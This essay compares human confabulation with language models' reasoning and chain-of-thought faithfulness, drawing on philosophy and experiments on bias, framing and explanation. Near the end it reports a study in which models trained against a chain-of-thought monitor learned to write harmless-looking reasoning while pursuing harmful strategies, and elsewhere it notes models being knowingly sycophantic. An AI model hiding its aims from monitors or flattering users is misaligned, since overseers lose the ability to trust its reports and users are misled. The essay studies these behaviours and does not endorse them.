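Suppose the odds of being a doctor are 2 to 1 for the man and 1 to 2 for the woman, and that 50% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. Given that both people perform surgery, the man's odds become 100 to 1 and the woman's 25 to 1, so Person X is right, though the probabilities are close, at 99% and 96%. But in a separate task about doctors and nurses, the models' answer was almost always that no nurses perform surgery. On that assumption, both people are certainly doctors, so Person X is wrong.

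The charge of hypocrisy therefore applies more to people, because they thought that some nurses do perform surgery. The models' low ratings for accuracy can be justified, but that does not explain why their ratings for fairness were so low.

The doctor-and-nurse task provides clearer evidence that irrelevant changes sway models more than people. Participants estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery either before or after they judged the man and woman. On a scale where 0 means the order made no difference and 1 is the maximum, the effect was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude. In all 210 runs where Claude made the estimates first, it was 100% certain that the person who had performed surgery was the doctor. When it made them afterwards, its median answer was 95%. Vitali and Banaji tested only these two models, both now old.

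### Asking a copy that has not seen the detail

A manager who wants to ignore an applicant's gender after reading the name on the file can ask herself what she would have decided without knowing it. But people are poor at imagining that they do not know something. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike the manager, a model can also send the question to a fresh copy of itself with the biasing detail removed.

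The researchers used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They measured how far each answer was from the model's answer without that information. The figures are differences in the log odds of "yes", so 0 would mean race and gender had no effect.

| Instruction to the model | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
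| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Telling the models to ignore the information reduced some of their preferences for particular groups but moved their answers further from the ones they gave without the information. A difference of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 47. That does not always change the decision, because a model almost certain to say "yes" can become much less certain and still say it.

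Christian and Mazor then let the models consult copies of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 30%. The questions they sent sometimes still contained clues, such as "he" or "she". To test the effect of removing the information properly, the researchers gave each model the answer of a copy that had not seen it. Both models usually adopted that answer, and neither then showed a significant preference for any group.

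The method worked less well against sycophancy. The models judged 60 disputes between the user and someone else, and could see the decision of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it favoured the other person. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The difference shows that they still favoured the user after seeing an unbiased answer, but they may have found the user's case more convincing without recognising why.

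People can use a similar check only if they plan ahead, for example by having an assistant remove the names from the files before the manager reads them. A model can do so at any point, if it or someone else recognises which detail might bias it. The disease problem is harder because a neutral copy would still need some description of the outcomes. A model could instead give each wording to a separate copy of itself and check whether the answers differ, though Christian and Mazor did not test this.

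## Does giving false reasons show that a person is not responding to reasons?

Giving false reasons does not by itself show that a person is not responding to reasons, because she can decide for good reasons and then explain the decision incorrectly. Her decision fails to respond to reasons only if something other than reasons settled it, such as the order of the options, and a false explanation is weak evidence of that. Philosophers disagree about how much such influences should worry us, and about what people are doing when they give reasons for a choice.

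### Doris's case for scepticism

The philosopher John Doris set out the worry in a 2015 book, *Talking to Our Selves*. Doris (2018), in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, illustrates it with elections. Candidates listed first on a ballot may gain several percentage points, but people don't say that they voted for someone because the name was at the top. The sceptical argument has five steps:

1. Some behaviour has causes that the person would not accept as reasons for it if she knew about them. Doris calls these causes defeaters.
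2. When a defeater produces someone's behaviour, she is not exercising the kind of agency that makes people morally responsible.
3. We are justified in treating someone as responsible only if we can confidently rule out a defeater.
4. We cannot confidently rule one out for any particular act.
5. We are therefore never justified in treating anyone as responsible for an act.

Giving in to temptation is different, because when Doris eats a doughnut against his better judgement, he still recognises its taste as a reason to eat it. The voter doesn't see ballot order as a reason at all, so she can't weigh it. Doris thinks theories like Fischer and Ravizza's need to explain such cases in detail, though he doesn't claim that they can't.

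As with the stockings, results from a whole electorate don't show which voters the order swayed. Smith and Miller treated this as an objection, but Doris makes it part of his argument. Suppose a candidate gets 50% of the vote when her name is lower down and 53% when it comes first. Ballot order then decided at least 3 of every 53 votes for her, or about 6%, and nobody can tell which ones. Doris adds that many small influences could act on the same decision. If ten unrelated influences each had a 6% chance of deciding a vote, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

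1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

These figures are invented, and real influences may partly cancel out. But Doris's argument doesn't depend on any particular figure. He thinks nobody knows how common defeaters are, so we can't dismiss them as rare.

The third step is the easiest to question. Doris defends it on ethical grounds, arguing that if we blame or reward someone and later learn that a defeater was at work, we should not turn out to have wronged anyone. This is a reasonable demand on a court that is about to send someone to prison, but less reasonable when we thank a friend for her kindness, because a mistake would do little harm and never thanking anyone would also be unfair. A standard that weighed both kinds of mistake would allow much everyday praise and blame.

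### Agency without accurate self-knowledge

Doris rejects the sceptical conclusion. He thinks philosophers have made it hard to answer by assuming that responsible people must reflect accurately on their own motives. On his theory, people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values. By values he means strong, fairly stable desires that guide people's plans and that they would be willing to cite in defence of those plans. They don't need to know they are acting on these values. For example, a man may think he is being honest when he is being cruel, and we would still hold him responsible for the hurt. The example fits the definition awkwardly, since few people would defend themselves by citing a wish to be cruel.

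False beliefs about themselves can even help people act on their values. In one study that Doris cites, married people put their chance of divorce at 10% on average, while researchers often estimated 40% to 60%. He speculates that couples who overestimate their control over a troubled marriage are more willing to try counselling, which often works.

Doris also thinks that people work out who they are in conversation, where satisfying the listener matters more than giving an accurate explanation. A woman who says she keeps her promises may keep one partly to live up to that description. Other people can also correct how she describes herself, for instance by pointing out that she always comes home miserable from her "dream job".

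Doris would judge what someone values by looking at what she says and does over a long period. If her choices keep fitting a value, he thinks the value explains them better than a long run of coincidental defeaters would. But defeaters can be systematic. A manager with an unconscious bias against women may show it every time she hires, so her decisions could form a clear pattern that has nothing to do with her values. We would need evidence to distinguish such a bias from a value. If she values experience, for example, she should also hire women who have more of it than the male applicants.

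### A wrong explanation for a good decision

Doris's argument is about what causes a decision, and a person can be right or wrong about that cause whether or not it is a reason.

| What settled the decision | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A reason | A manager rejects an applicant over a forged licence and says so | A chess player moves to protect her king but says she was preparing an attack |
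| Something else | A manager takes the top file and admits it | A manager takes the top file and cites the candidate's experience |

The manager who admits she took the top file is more honest than the one who cites experience, but her choice was no more responsive to reasons. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, the chess player responded to the danger to her king if she would have left the king alone had it been safe, whatever she said afterwards. Doris agrees that people can exercise agency without much conscious thought, as in skilled actions and habitual kindness.

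Ballot order may have tipped the voter towards one of two candidates she found almost equally acceptable, but she could still have responded to a serious reason against him, such as news that he had committed fraud, just as the manager would have noticed a forged degree. That may be enough for her to count as a responsible voter. But a manager who responds to serious reasons could still reject a slightly better job applicant because of where her file lay.

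### Borg's defence of common sense

In *Acting for Reasons*, Borg (2024) defends common-sense psychology, the view that people act on what they believe and want. For example, someone opens the cookie jar because she wants a cookie and thinks there is one inside. As Borg told Mölder (2025) in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, the claim is that adults typically act for the reasons they have, not that they always do so or always do it properly.

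*In Defence of Individual Rationality* (Borg, 2022) argues that psychologists find people irrational partly because they set the standard too high. They expect people to consider all the evidence, follow the rules of logic and probability, and find the best possible option. Borg thinks a rational person may settle for a good enough option, look at only some of the evidence, and use whatever method suits the problem. Someone who has decided to buy a Honda can reasonably skip Toyota advertisements to save her attention for something else.

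Borg also suggests that people often give sensible answers to questions they understand differently from the experimenter. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Borg proposes that they take "$1 more" to mean the extra amount they would have to pay for the bat after buying the ball. This proposal seems strained, because people who answer 10 cents can come to see their mistake, which would be odd if they had correctly answered the question they heard.

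The lower standard suits some versions of the hiring case. A manager who reads files from the top and stops at the first good candidate is saving time, and the order matters only because she has to start somewhere. She is wrong to say that this candidate had the most experience, but her method may be reasonable for a temporary job. The standard does not suit another case, from *Human agency* (Borg, 2019), in which someone thinks he offered Jones a job because of Jones's expertise, but Jones's race, gender or class influenced him. Those traits are not evidence of who would do the job well, so being influenced by them does not count as relying on a limited sample of the evidence.

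Borg's best argument is that common-sense psychology predicts behaviour well. In an example Borg takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a lecturer tells her host by phone that she will be on the 3 p.m. flight next Thursday, and both turn up at the airport. If one is missing, the most likely cause is the airline or the traffic. Such predictions would often fail if people's beliefs and plans had little to do with their behaviour.

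But the example concerns a plan that both people have stated and have good reason to keep. We can learn little from it about choices between similar options, where position and order have most of their influence. The example also doesn't fully answer Doris, who can accept that people usually act for reasons and still ask how we know that someone did so in a particular case. Borg's reply succeeds only if "usually" is good enough, which again depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

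### Giving reasons to persuade other people

The discussion so far has treated a stated reason as a report of what caused a choice. In *Bounded rationality in a social world* (2020), the psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argue that the function of reason is instead to produce and evaluate justifications and arguments in social settings. Crooked Timber's *Skepticism and human reason* (2023) quotes their view that people produce reasons "to justify our actions or beliefs, and to convince others".

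On this theory, people are lazy and biased when they produce reasons but more careful when they judge other people's. In an interview with Prosocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which small groups solve problems. Members begin with weak arguments for their own answers, but whoever has the best solution is much more likely to convince the others. Borg explains that Mercier and Sperber think one-sidedness can even help a group, because members then hear a strong case for each option.

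If Mercier and Sperber are right, the manager who cites her candidate's experience is making a case for the hire. A colleague should then ask whether the candidate is experienced and whether experience is a good reason to hire her. If the colleague finds a more experienced applicant, the manager's reaction would show whether she responds to reasons. Judging her only by her first answer, before anyone has objected, would underestimate how well she responds to them.

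The group experiments are less informative about decisions where nobody can demonstrate the right answer. Few of the students who argued with an interviewer about Julie and Mark changed their verdict. Sometimes the listener does want to know the cause of a decision. An employer investigating discrimination needs to find out what caused the manager's choice, and can't learn that from a good argument for the candidate. Mercier and Sperber's theory explains why stated reasons are often poor evidence of causes, but it doesn't make them better evidence.

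### Living up to an invented reason

Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, argue that people also use explanations to shape what they do next. They imagine a shopper in a version of the stockings experiment where the pairs really differ. She chooses a pair because of its position but says she chose it for its knitting pattern. From then on she buys only stockings with that pattern and recommends them to friends. She was wrong about what caused her first choice, but she has since made it true that she prefers the pattern. Strijbos and de Bruin think she has therefore earned the authority to speak about that preference afterward.

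A person who sincerely states a commitment also has to live up to it. In another of Strijbos and de Bruin's examples, a father concludes that time with his children matters more than promotion but keeps working late. Each time his wife complains, he thinks it over and reaches the same conclusion, until she stops listening. He also needs to change his habits. They take this emphasis on self-regulation from the philosopher Victoria McGeer. It gives them a second way to identify confabulation, which is that the person can't live up to what she says about herself.

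*The Self as Narrator* (Velleman, 2009) discusses the related idea that people can in some sense create themselves. On Velleman's view, as summarised in *Living as storytelling* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2006), a person judges what would make sense as the next step in her story and then acts to make the story true. If she understands her behaviour only in retrospect, she has discovered something about her life instead of creating it. By that standard, the shopper's later purchases were fully intentional actions, but her first choice was not, because she had no such understanding when she made it.

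These views explain how a false reason can become a real one, but only for later choices. If the manager starts comparing experience carefully next year, that won't help the applicant she overlooked this year. An invented reason can also make later choices worse. A director who explains a biased choice by saying she values confidence may start looking for confidence and keep finding it in the same kind of man.

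### What the director gains and Arya loses

Bortolotti treats confabulation as a fault in what the person knows. A director whose unconscious bias led her to prefer Tim to Arya explains her choice without good grounds, and she also commits herself to further false beliefs, that Tim was more confident and had more experience. Confabulation can be less harmful. A shopper who picks a nightgown because it is on the right may say she chose it for its softness, and she may be right that it is the softest.

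Bortolotti argues that people who confabulate still know what they chose, even though they don't know how they came to choose it. Jefferson holds that they do lack self-knowledge, because they credit themselves with beliefs and feelings they did not have. Both could be right about the director, who knows that she picked Tim but is wrong about what she was thinking when she did.

People seldom say "I don't know", because they don't realise that they don't know. The director may never have heard of implicit bias. She may have learned about it in training but refuse to believe that it applies to her, or she may find it an implausible explanation for her own decision.

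Bortolotti thinks confabulating also has benefits. It helps people see themselves as competent and consistent, which keeps them motivated. Among graduates looking for work, for example, those who played down how much their preferences had changed were more likely to get desirable job offers. An explanation also gives other people something to discuss and correct, so it can lead to better-founded beliefs.

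In the hiring case, however, the director gets most of the benefit while Arya suffers much of the harm. The director would learn something only if a colleague who had seen both applications pointed out that Arya was just as good. Otherwise, the explanation makes the decision look sound and gives nobody a reason to check it.

Saying "I'm not sure why I preferred him" would be a better prompt to re-examine the choice than giving a false reason. Bortolotti replies that listeners may take such an answer to mean that the choice had no reason, which would end the discussion. That is plausible for a choice between stockings, but an employer who hears that a director had no reason for rejecting an applicant should want to know more. Bortolotti accepts that the benefits of confabulation do not cancel its costs, and suggests helping people to counteract such influences so that they have better reasons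 to see themselves as competent.

### The woman who explains the wrong face

Suppose Eva chooses a photograph of a solemn woman, and the experimenter secretly swaps it for one of a smiling woman. Eva doesn't notice, and says she chose the woman for her smile. The philosophers would reach different conclusions about her partly because they are judging different things.

Her original choice may have been responsive to reasons. She may have liked the solemn expression, and we can't learn whether she did from what she later says about a smile. To apply Fischer and Ravizza's test, we would vary the photographs and see whether her choices changed in an understandable way. Doris's sceptic would say we can't rule out a defeater, such as which side the photograph was on, but he could say the same if the experimenter had handed her the right card.

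The sceptic has a stronger case against Eva's acceptance of the smiling face, because a card trick caused it, and she would not regard the trick as a reason. Her acceptance can be defended under Borg's lower standard. Eva had just watched the experimenter pass her the card, so she reasonably inferred from limited evidence that it was the one she had chosen, though the experimenter had arranged for that inference to be wrong.

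Mercier and Sperber's theory implies that Eva used reasons as people normally do. She offered an acceptable case for the choice, and since nobody objected, she didn't need to look for a better one. Doris would call her explanation a rationalisation, without implying bad faith, and would not judge her agency from one episode. He thinks that social convention pushes people in these experiments, without their realising it, to give an answer. More recent evidence suggests that some participants notice the swap and knowingly play along, but Eva is not one of them. Bortolotti would say that Eva's explanation is ill-grounded, even though the woman in the photograph really is smiling. Bortolotti's usual defence of people who confabulate, that they at least know what they chose, doesn't apply to Eva.

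Strijbos and de Bruin would also want to know what Eva does next. Some participants come to like the face they were given, at least for a while. If Eva goes on to prefer smiling faces, what she said about her taste will have become true, but she still won't have chosen this woman for her smile.

### What confabulation damages

Experiments can separate three capacities. Confabulation always involves a failure of one of them, accurate self-report, even if the stated reason happens to be correct.

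Giving a false reason does not directly affect a person's sensitivity to reasons. A manager who wrongly explains one hire can still turn down the next applicant because of a forged licence. Her false explanation may indirectly harm her sensitivity if she believes it and relies on it later, as the director might if she keeps looking for confidence. Only a test of her decisions could show whether that has happened.

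In ordinary confabulation, people can also still recognise their own choices. The shopper who invents a reason for taking the rightmost stockings knows which pair she took. Eva is wrong about which face she chose, but her confabulation didn't cause that mistake. She invented a reason for choosing the smiling woman because she already believed she had chosen her.

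## Are language models asked to meet demands that people fail?

Critics expect language models to do several things that people often fail to do, such as name every important influence on an answer. People are better at meeting another demand, which is to stand by what they say and do. If people can fail a demand and still respond to reasons, then failing it doesn't prove that a model can't, though the human failure doesn't prove that a model can respond to reasons either.

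### Naming what mattered

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold that a chain of thought explains an answer only if it names all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They don't ask a model to put every internal computation into words, but each step it writes has to affect the answer. A step fails this test if the model would give the same answer after someone replaced the step with its opposite. The answer also can't depend on an important factor the model left out, such as a hint in the question.

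They press this demand because other researchers rely on chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 needed the chain of thought to be a true record of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

People only partly meet the demand to report what influenced them. They can report fairly well how much a home's kitchen mattered to them, but most of the people Maier helped solve a problem by swinging a cord never mentioned that hint. Barez and colleagues accept that their standard "seems higher than what we expect of humans".

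### Keeping a judgement when the wording changes

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe a second demand, robustness. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor will suspect that she memorised the answers. Critics reason the same way about models. For example, Ullman (2023) found that small changes to a task affected how well models seemed to understand what people believe.

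People fail the strict version of this demand, as the disease problem shows, and philosophers who already know the problem do no better. People also miss changes that should affect their answer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a test of people and 46 open-weight models on everyday cause-and-effect problems in which changing one word changed the right answer. People and models tended to fail on similar problems. One model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual people's answers as closely as people matched one another's in 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format.

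### Standing by what one has said

Keshet asks for something that most adults can do. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its acts as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot regard their outputs as their own.
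5. So language models are not morally responsible.

A person who breaks a promise can recognise that she broke it and either defend what she did or admit it was wrong. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. A model may state in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking one in another. Keshet holds that the model can't reconcile the two or treat either as its own view.

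People can be wrong about which views are theirs. Over half the people in the Swedish park survey argued for the opposite of a moral view they had given minutes earlier. But most of them apparently took the reversed view to be their own, so in defending it they still did the kind of thing Keshet has in mind.

Since adults generally meet this demand, pointing to their failures does not answer Keshet's argument. A better reply is to question its fourth step, which Keshet supports partly by claiming that a system that predicts and samples tokens is not guided by reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that explaining a system's output by token prediction may be compatible with explaining it by reasons. We can explain a person's decision by the activity of her nerve cells without denying that she had a reason for it. Someone who thinks that token prediction rules out reasons needs to explain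 why the activity of nerve cells does not also rule them out.

Keshet can reply that people's thoughts mean something to them, whatever their nerve cells are doing. The dispute then returns to whether anything means something to a model.

### The parity argument

The argument that a model's failings are no worse than ours runs as follows, where D is any demand that critics make:

1. People often fail to meet D.
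2. People respond to reasons.
3. So an agent can respond to reasons without meeting D.
4. So a model's failure to meet D does not by itself show that the model doesn't respond to reasons.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued along these lines in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). A difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors, and a person may be unaware of some of them or need far too many words to list the rest. We accept that her explanation leaves things out, so why expect more from a model? (The author later called the post's account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment confused, but kept the conclusion.)

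Barez and colleagues can reply that they ask models to mention only the important factors. This is a good answer to the objection that a full explanation would be too long, since a model needs only a few words to mention a professor's opinion. But people leave out important factors too, so the reply doesn't answer the objection that models are being asked to meet a demand that people fail.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls the mistake that the argument corrects "anthropofabulation", which means judging a nonhuman system against an inflated picture of what people can do. Buckner was writing mainly about networks that recognise images or play games, and deliberately set language aside, but the same mistake is possible with language models.

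The parity argument proves that meeting D is not necessary for responding to reasons, but it doesn't prove that models respond to reasons. Similarly, penguins show that a bird doesn't have to fly, but we can't conclude from this that something is a bird because it can't fly.

The demand D must also be the same for people and models. Cheung and colleagues found that most models leaned towards "no" regardless of how a question was worded, while people did not. People are swayed by the words "saved" and "die", but this doesn't excuse the models, because people met the demand not to favour "no" in general.

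The second premise is true of people in general but not of every choice they make. It is false, for example, when someone chooses a pair of stockings only because of its position. Similarly, a model that changes its answer because of a label may still be able to respond to reasons, but it didn't do so for that answer.

### How much a failed test should count

A failure that proves nothing by itself can still be evidence. By Bayes' rule,

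odds after a failure = odds before × P(fails | responds to reasons) / P(fails | does not)

Suppose that 90% of agents that respond to reasons fail a test, and that all other agents fail it. If we start with even odds that a model responds to reasons, a failure changes them to 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 47%. A failure is therefore very weak evidence that the model doesn't respond to reasons. A pass would show that it does, because in this example only agents that respond to reasons ever pass.

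Weak evidence can add up. If a model failed ten such tests and the failures were independent, the odds would fall to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 to 1 (a probability of 26%). But failures on ten tests with planted cues probably share many causes, so the tenth would add much less evidence than the first.

Some failures even count in a model's favour. Lanham and others (2023) corrupted models' chains of thought and checked whether their answers changed to match. A model that ignores the inserted error and answers correctly fails this test. Nostalgebraist compares the test to asking someone which language is most common in Paris, using a machine to make her say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then giving her back control of her voice just before she answers.

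If she says "French", she contradicts the reasoning she spoke aloud, and her explanation was unfaithful by the experiment's standard. But someone who responds to reasons should say "French". Suppose 95% of agents that respond to reasons would say it, compared with 50% of other agents. Failing the test in this way would then raise the probability that she responds to reasons from 50% to about 66%.

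### Do people and models fail for the same reasons?

Human results show how often an agent that responds to reasons leaves an influence out of its explanation. A model that responds to reasons might do so less often, for instance because it usually has the cue in writing. Suppose there is a 50% probability that a model responds to reasons. If 40% of models that respond to reasons would omit the influence, and all models that don't respond to reasons would omit it, then an omission would lower that probability to about 29%. Human failure rates are therefore a good guide to models only if people and models fail for similar reasons.

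Grzankowski and colleagues describe some failures that look similar. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Early or smaller models often did the same. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models tend to repeat this answer, and they kept giving it even when the riddle stated that the mother had died in the crash.

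In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer too quickly. Nobody concludes from the question about Moses that people can't reason. Other model failures have causes that people don't share. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limitation of perception, which is weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

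In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a May 2026 post on a statistics blog, Jessica rejects such comparisons because we have no solid grounds for thinking that similar processes produce people's and models' reports of their reasoning, even if both are imperfect. Jessica adds that words such as "reasoning" and "intention" get their meaning partly from inner experience. People can feel the difference between thinking something through and, for example, making sensible remarks in a meeting without paying attention. Judging people and machines only by their words ignores that difference.

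Similar mistakes are weak evidence of similar processes, because language models learn from human writing and could have picked up the mistakes there. But the parity argument doesn't assume that the processes are alike. It holds that if people can make these mistakes and still respond to reasons, the mistakes alone don't show that models fail to. This removes one objection to the view that models respond to reasons, but leaves open whether they do. Only someone who wants to use human failure rates to calculate how much a model's failure should count needs to assume similar processes.

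The point about inner experience is harder to assess. People's sense of their own reasoning can mislead them, as it misled the shoppers, who were sure that position had not affected their choice. Jessica could reply that a feeling can give a word its meaning even if the feeling is sometimes wrong. One reader commented that emotion and subjective experience may well be uniquely human, but that attempts to separate human reasoning from machine reasoning fall short. The reader has a good case about responding to reasons, which requires a system to recognise considerations and adjust to them but doesn't obviously require it to feel anything. Keshet would disagree, because on Keshet's view a system recognises a reason only if the reason means something to it.

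### The other evidence about people and models

A colleague who fails one of these tests has passed thousands of informal ones. She takes an umbrella when the forecast is bad, and drops a plan when she learns it is too expensive. Suppose this makes us 99% sure that she responds to reasons. Failing the test that 90% of such agents fail would lower that to 98.9%. If we had started at 20% for a model, the same failure would lower it to about 18%. The failure changes neither figure much, so any difference in how we judge the colleague and the model must come from the other evidence.

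Conversation may be evidence that a model has a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argued that after a lifetime of letters from a pen friend, we would never need to see him to infer that he had a mind, and that it would be arbitrary to deny this only because he turned out to be a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues think we may credit models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense unless we find good evidence against it. They are more cautious about rational deliberation and moral agency, which may require much more, so they don't argue that models have everything a responsible person has.

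A model's conversation is also weaker evidence of responding to reasons than a pen friend's letters. Developers train models on vast amounts of human writing, so a model might write sensible replies even if it didn't respond to reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues accept a similar argument about consciousness, because training on people's descriptions of their experiences could explain why models produce similar ones. They reject it for reasoning because they think a system has to do a logic problem to predict the word that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…". But a system doesn't have to do the problem if it has seen the answer before, and any model will have seen this one. A model's answers to new problems, and to familiar problems changed slightly so that a different answer is correct, are better evidence than fluent conversation.

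Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put models through a harder kind of conversation. They were responding to a further demand, from Haas and others (2026), that a model should base its moral verdicts on morally relevant considerations and not merely produce acceptable ones. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer:

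1. The model gave a verdict and justified it.
2. Another model identified the main type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or an analogy, and asked the critical questions that go with that type.
3. The first model answered them.
4. Two models scored whether its claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict.

Henselmans and colleagues also ran these steps on the reasoning that came before the verdict, where they could read it. When defending their arguments, the models scored well above the minimum on every measure, and they did better with their original reasoning than with the justifications they gave afterwards. For each model, the main type of argument differed between the reasoning and the justification in at least 20% of dilemmas.

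Ordinary people might do no better, since many of the students who discussed Julie and Mark gave up their reasons after a single counterargument. But Henselmans and colleagues did not test people, and both models that scored the answers were also among the nine tested. A fluent model might also defend a verdict well even if its reasons had not produced it. The test is therefore better at finding bad arguments, such as self-contradictory ones, than at showing that a model responds to reasons.

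### Asking more of models anyway

Barez and colleagues give three reasons for asking more of a model's explanations than of a person's:

- In critical fields, investigators can check what people say against documents and licences. Researchers often use chains of thought without any such check.
- Training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its written reasoning, and people don't normally get such training.
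- Nobody may inspect a person's thoughts at will, but researchers may inspect a model's internal activity, so a closer match between the two is a realistic goal.

The point about training matters most for the parity argument. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others (2025), who trained models with a reward that depended partly on monitoring their chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies. If a model leaves out an influence because training rewarded the omission, the shopper's honest mistake doesn't excuse it, because the two failures have different causes.

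People also learn which reasons others will accept, so the contrast between them and language models isn't complete. Buckner describes an experiment in which Ehsan and others (2018) collected explanations from people playing the video game Frogger, then trained a system to attach them to similar moves by a program playing the game. Viewers preferred these human explanations, which had no direct causal link to the program's decisions. The more accurate an explanation was, the less viewers liked it, and the most accurate option was probably a list of the program's confidence in each move. Such an audience would encourage a person or a developer to choose an appealing explanation over an accurate one.

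Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines, but treats that as separate from whether a comparison is fair. Barez and colleagues' reasons are about when to trust an explanation. They don't show that a model whose explanation is incomplete ignored reasons when it chose its answer, and Barez and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### Putting a contradiction right

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that human failings differ in kind from those of models. A chatbot can state the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move. People also break rules they know, but if someone points out the contradiction, a person gives a reason or an excuse, thinks about it, and changes either what she does or what she believes. A chatbot apologises because developers trained it to, and often makes the same mistake again.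 Broersen thinks it has no mechanism for restoring consistency.

Some of the evidence on people supports this. The students whom Royzman and colleagues confronted agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn reasons they still believed. But people can also restore consistency in the wrong way. Someone who defends a moral answer that an experimenter secretly reversed has made her reasons fit her apparent view, and an excuse can hide a contradiction without correcting it.

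People may also fail to notice a contradiction until someone mentions it. Vitali and Banaji suggest that the models they tested lacked the introspection to reconcile their own estimates with their criticism of Person X. But people also made similar estimates and criticised Person X, and the experiment did not test how people or models would respond if someone pointed out the contradiction.

Broersen's argument about models relies on a thought experiment in which a model is trained on books that give the wrong rules of chess but record games played by the real ones. The model would learn to play by the real rules and state the wrong ones, and nothing in its training would signal a conflict. The example shows that learning to predict tokens doesn't guarantee a connection between a model's statements and its behavior, but a model trained on ordinary books could still have one.

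Broersen concedes that the written instructions developers often put in a model's context do guide its behaviour, but objects that the model obeys them only because it has already learned patterns of obedience. Yet people also have to learn how to follow a rule. A model that writes out the relevant rule of chess before it moves could use the rule in the same way.

One of Broersen's other examples is less convincing. When asked to stop replying, a chatbot agreed, then replied to the next message. The software always produces a reply, so the chatbot could not have kept its word whatever it had learned. Grzankowski and colleagues warn against inferring from such a failure that an agent lacks an ability, because something else may prevent the agent from showing it.

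Broersen doesn't expect to persuade people who care only about behaviour, since they can point out that chatbots make fewer such mistakes as training improves. But researchers can test part of the disagreement by looking at behaviour. On a very easy task, Kumaran and colleagues' model usually corrected wrong answers that the researchers had attributed to it, so models do sometimes correct such errors. In a harder test, researchers would point out a contradiction and then present a new case of the same kind a week later. A person might remember the correction, so researchers would need to test the model with and without the earlier conversation in its context.

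## Which standard of reason-responsiveness is fair?

The fair standard depends on what we want to decide. We should test a language model under favorable conditions to find out whether it can respond to reasons at all. But to decide whether to rely on its explanation of why a loan was refused, we need to know how it behaves in ordinary use, even if it would do better in a carefully arranged test.

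### Four possible standards

Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications, and the order in which the model reads them sometimes changes its choice. The company could compare the model with an ideally rational agent, a typical person doing the same task, or a qualified recruiter. It could also skip the comparison and limit how often order may change the choice, based on what the screening task requires.

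An ideally rational agent would never let the order matter. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) used a standard of this kind, counting reasoning as rational if it followed the rules of logic and probability. It tested seven models, all now old, on twelve puzzles, ten times each. GPT-4 reached the correct answer by correct reasoning 69.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Most of the models' wrong answers differed from the ones people tend to give, and a model often answered the same puzzle differently on different runs.

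This standard does not build human weaknesses into the test. But people fail it too, and psychologists devised many of these puzzles to show how often people break the same rules. It resembles the strong reasons-responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza found too strict for judging moral responsibility. Demanding definitions can also have absurd results. Buckner discusses critics who count something as "real" learning only if the learner can formally demonstrate it, which implies that children do not really learn to walk.

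The best argument for using a typical person as the standard is that people are the only undisputed example of agents that respond to reasons, so nothing should have to outperform them to count as such an agent. The parity argument relies on this. But a typical person is a poor guide to what is acceptable, because using one as the standard means accepting any failing that people share, however harmful. It can also penalise harmless differences. For example, Brain-Score, which Firestone (2020) discusses in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, rates models by how closely they match human behaviour and brain activity. A small child would almost certainly score low on behaviour, despite having a human brain.

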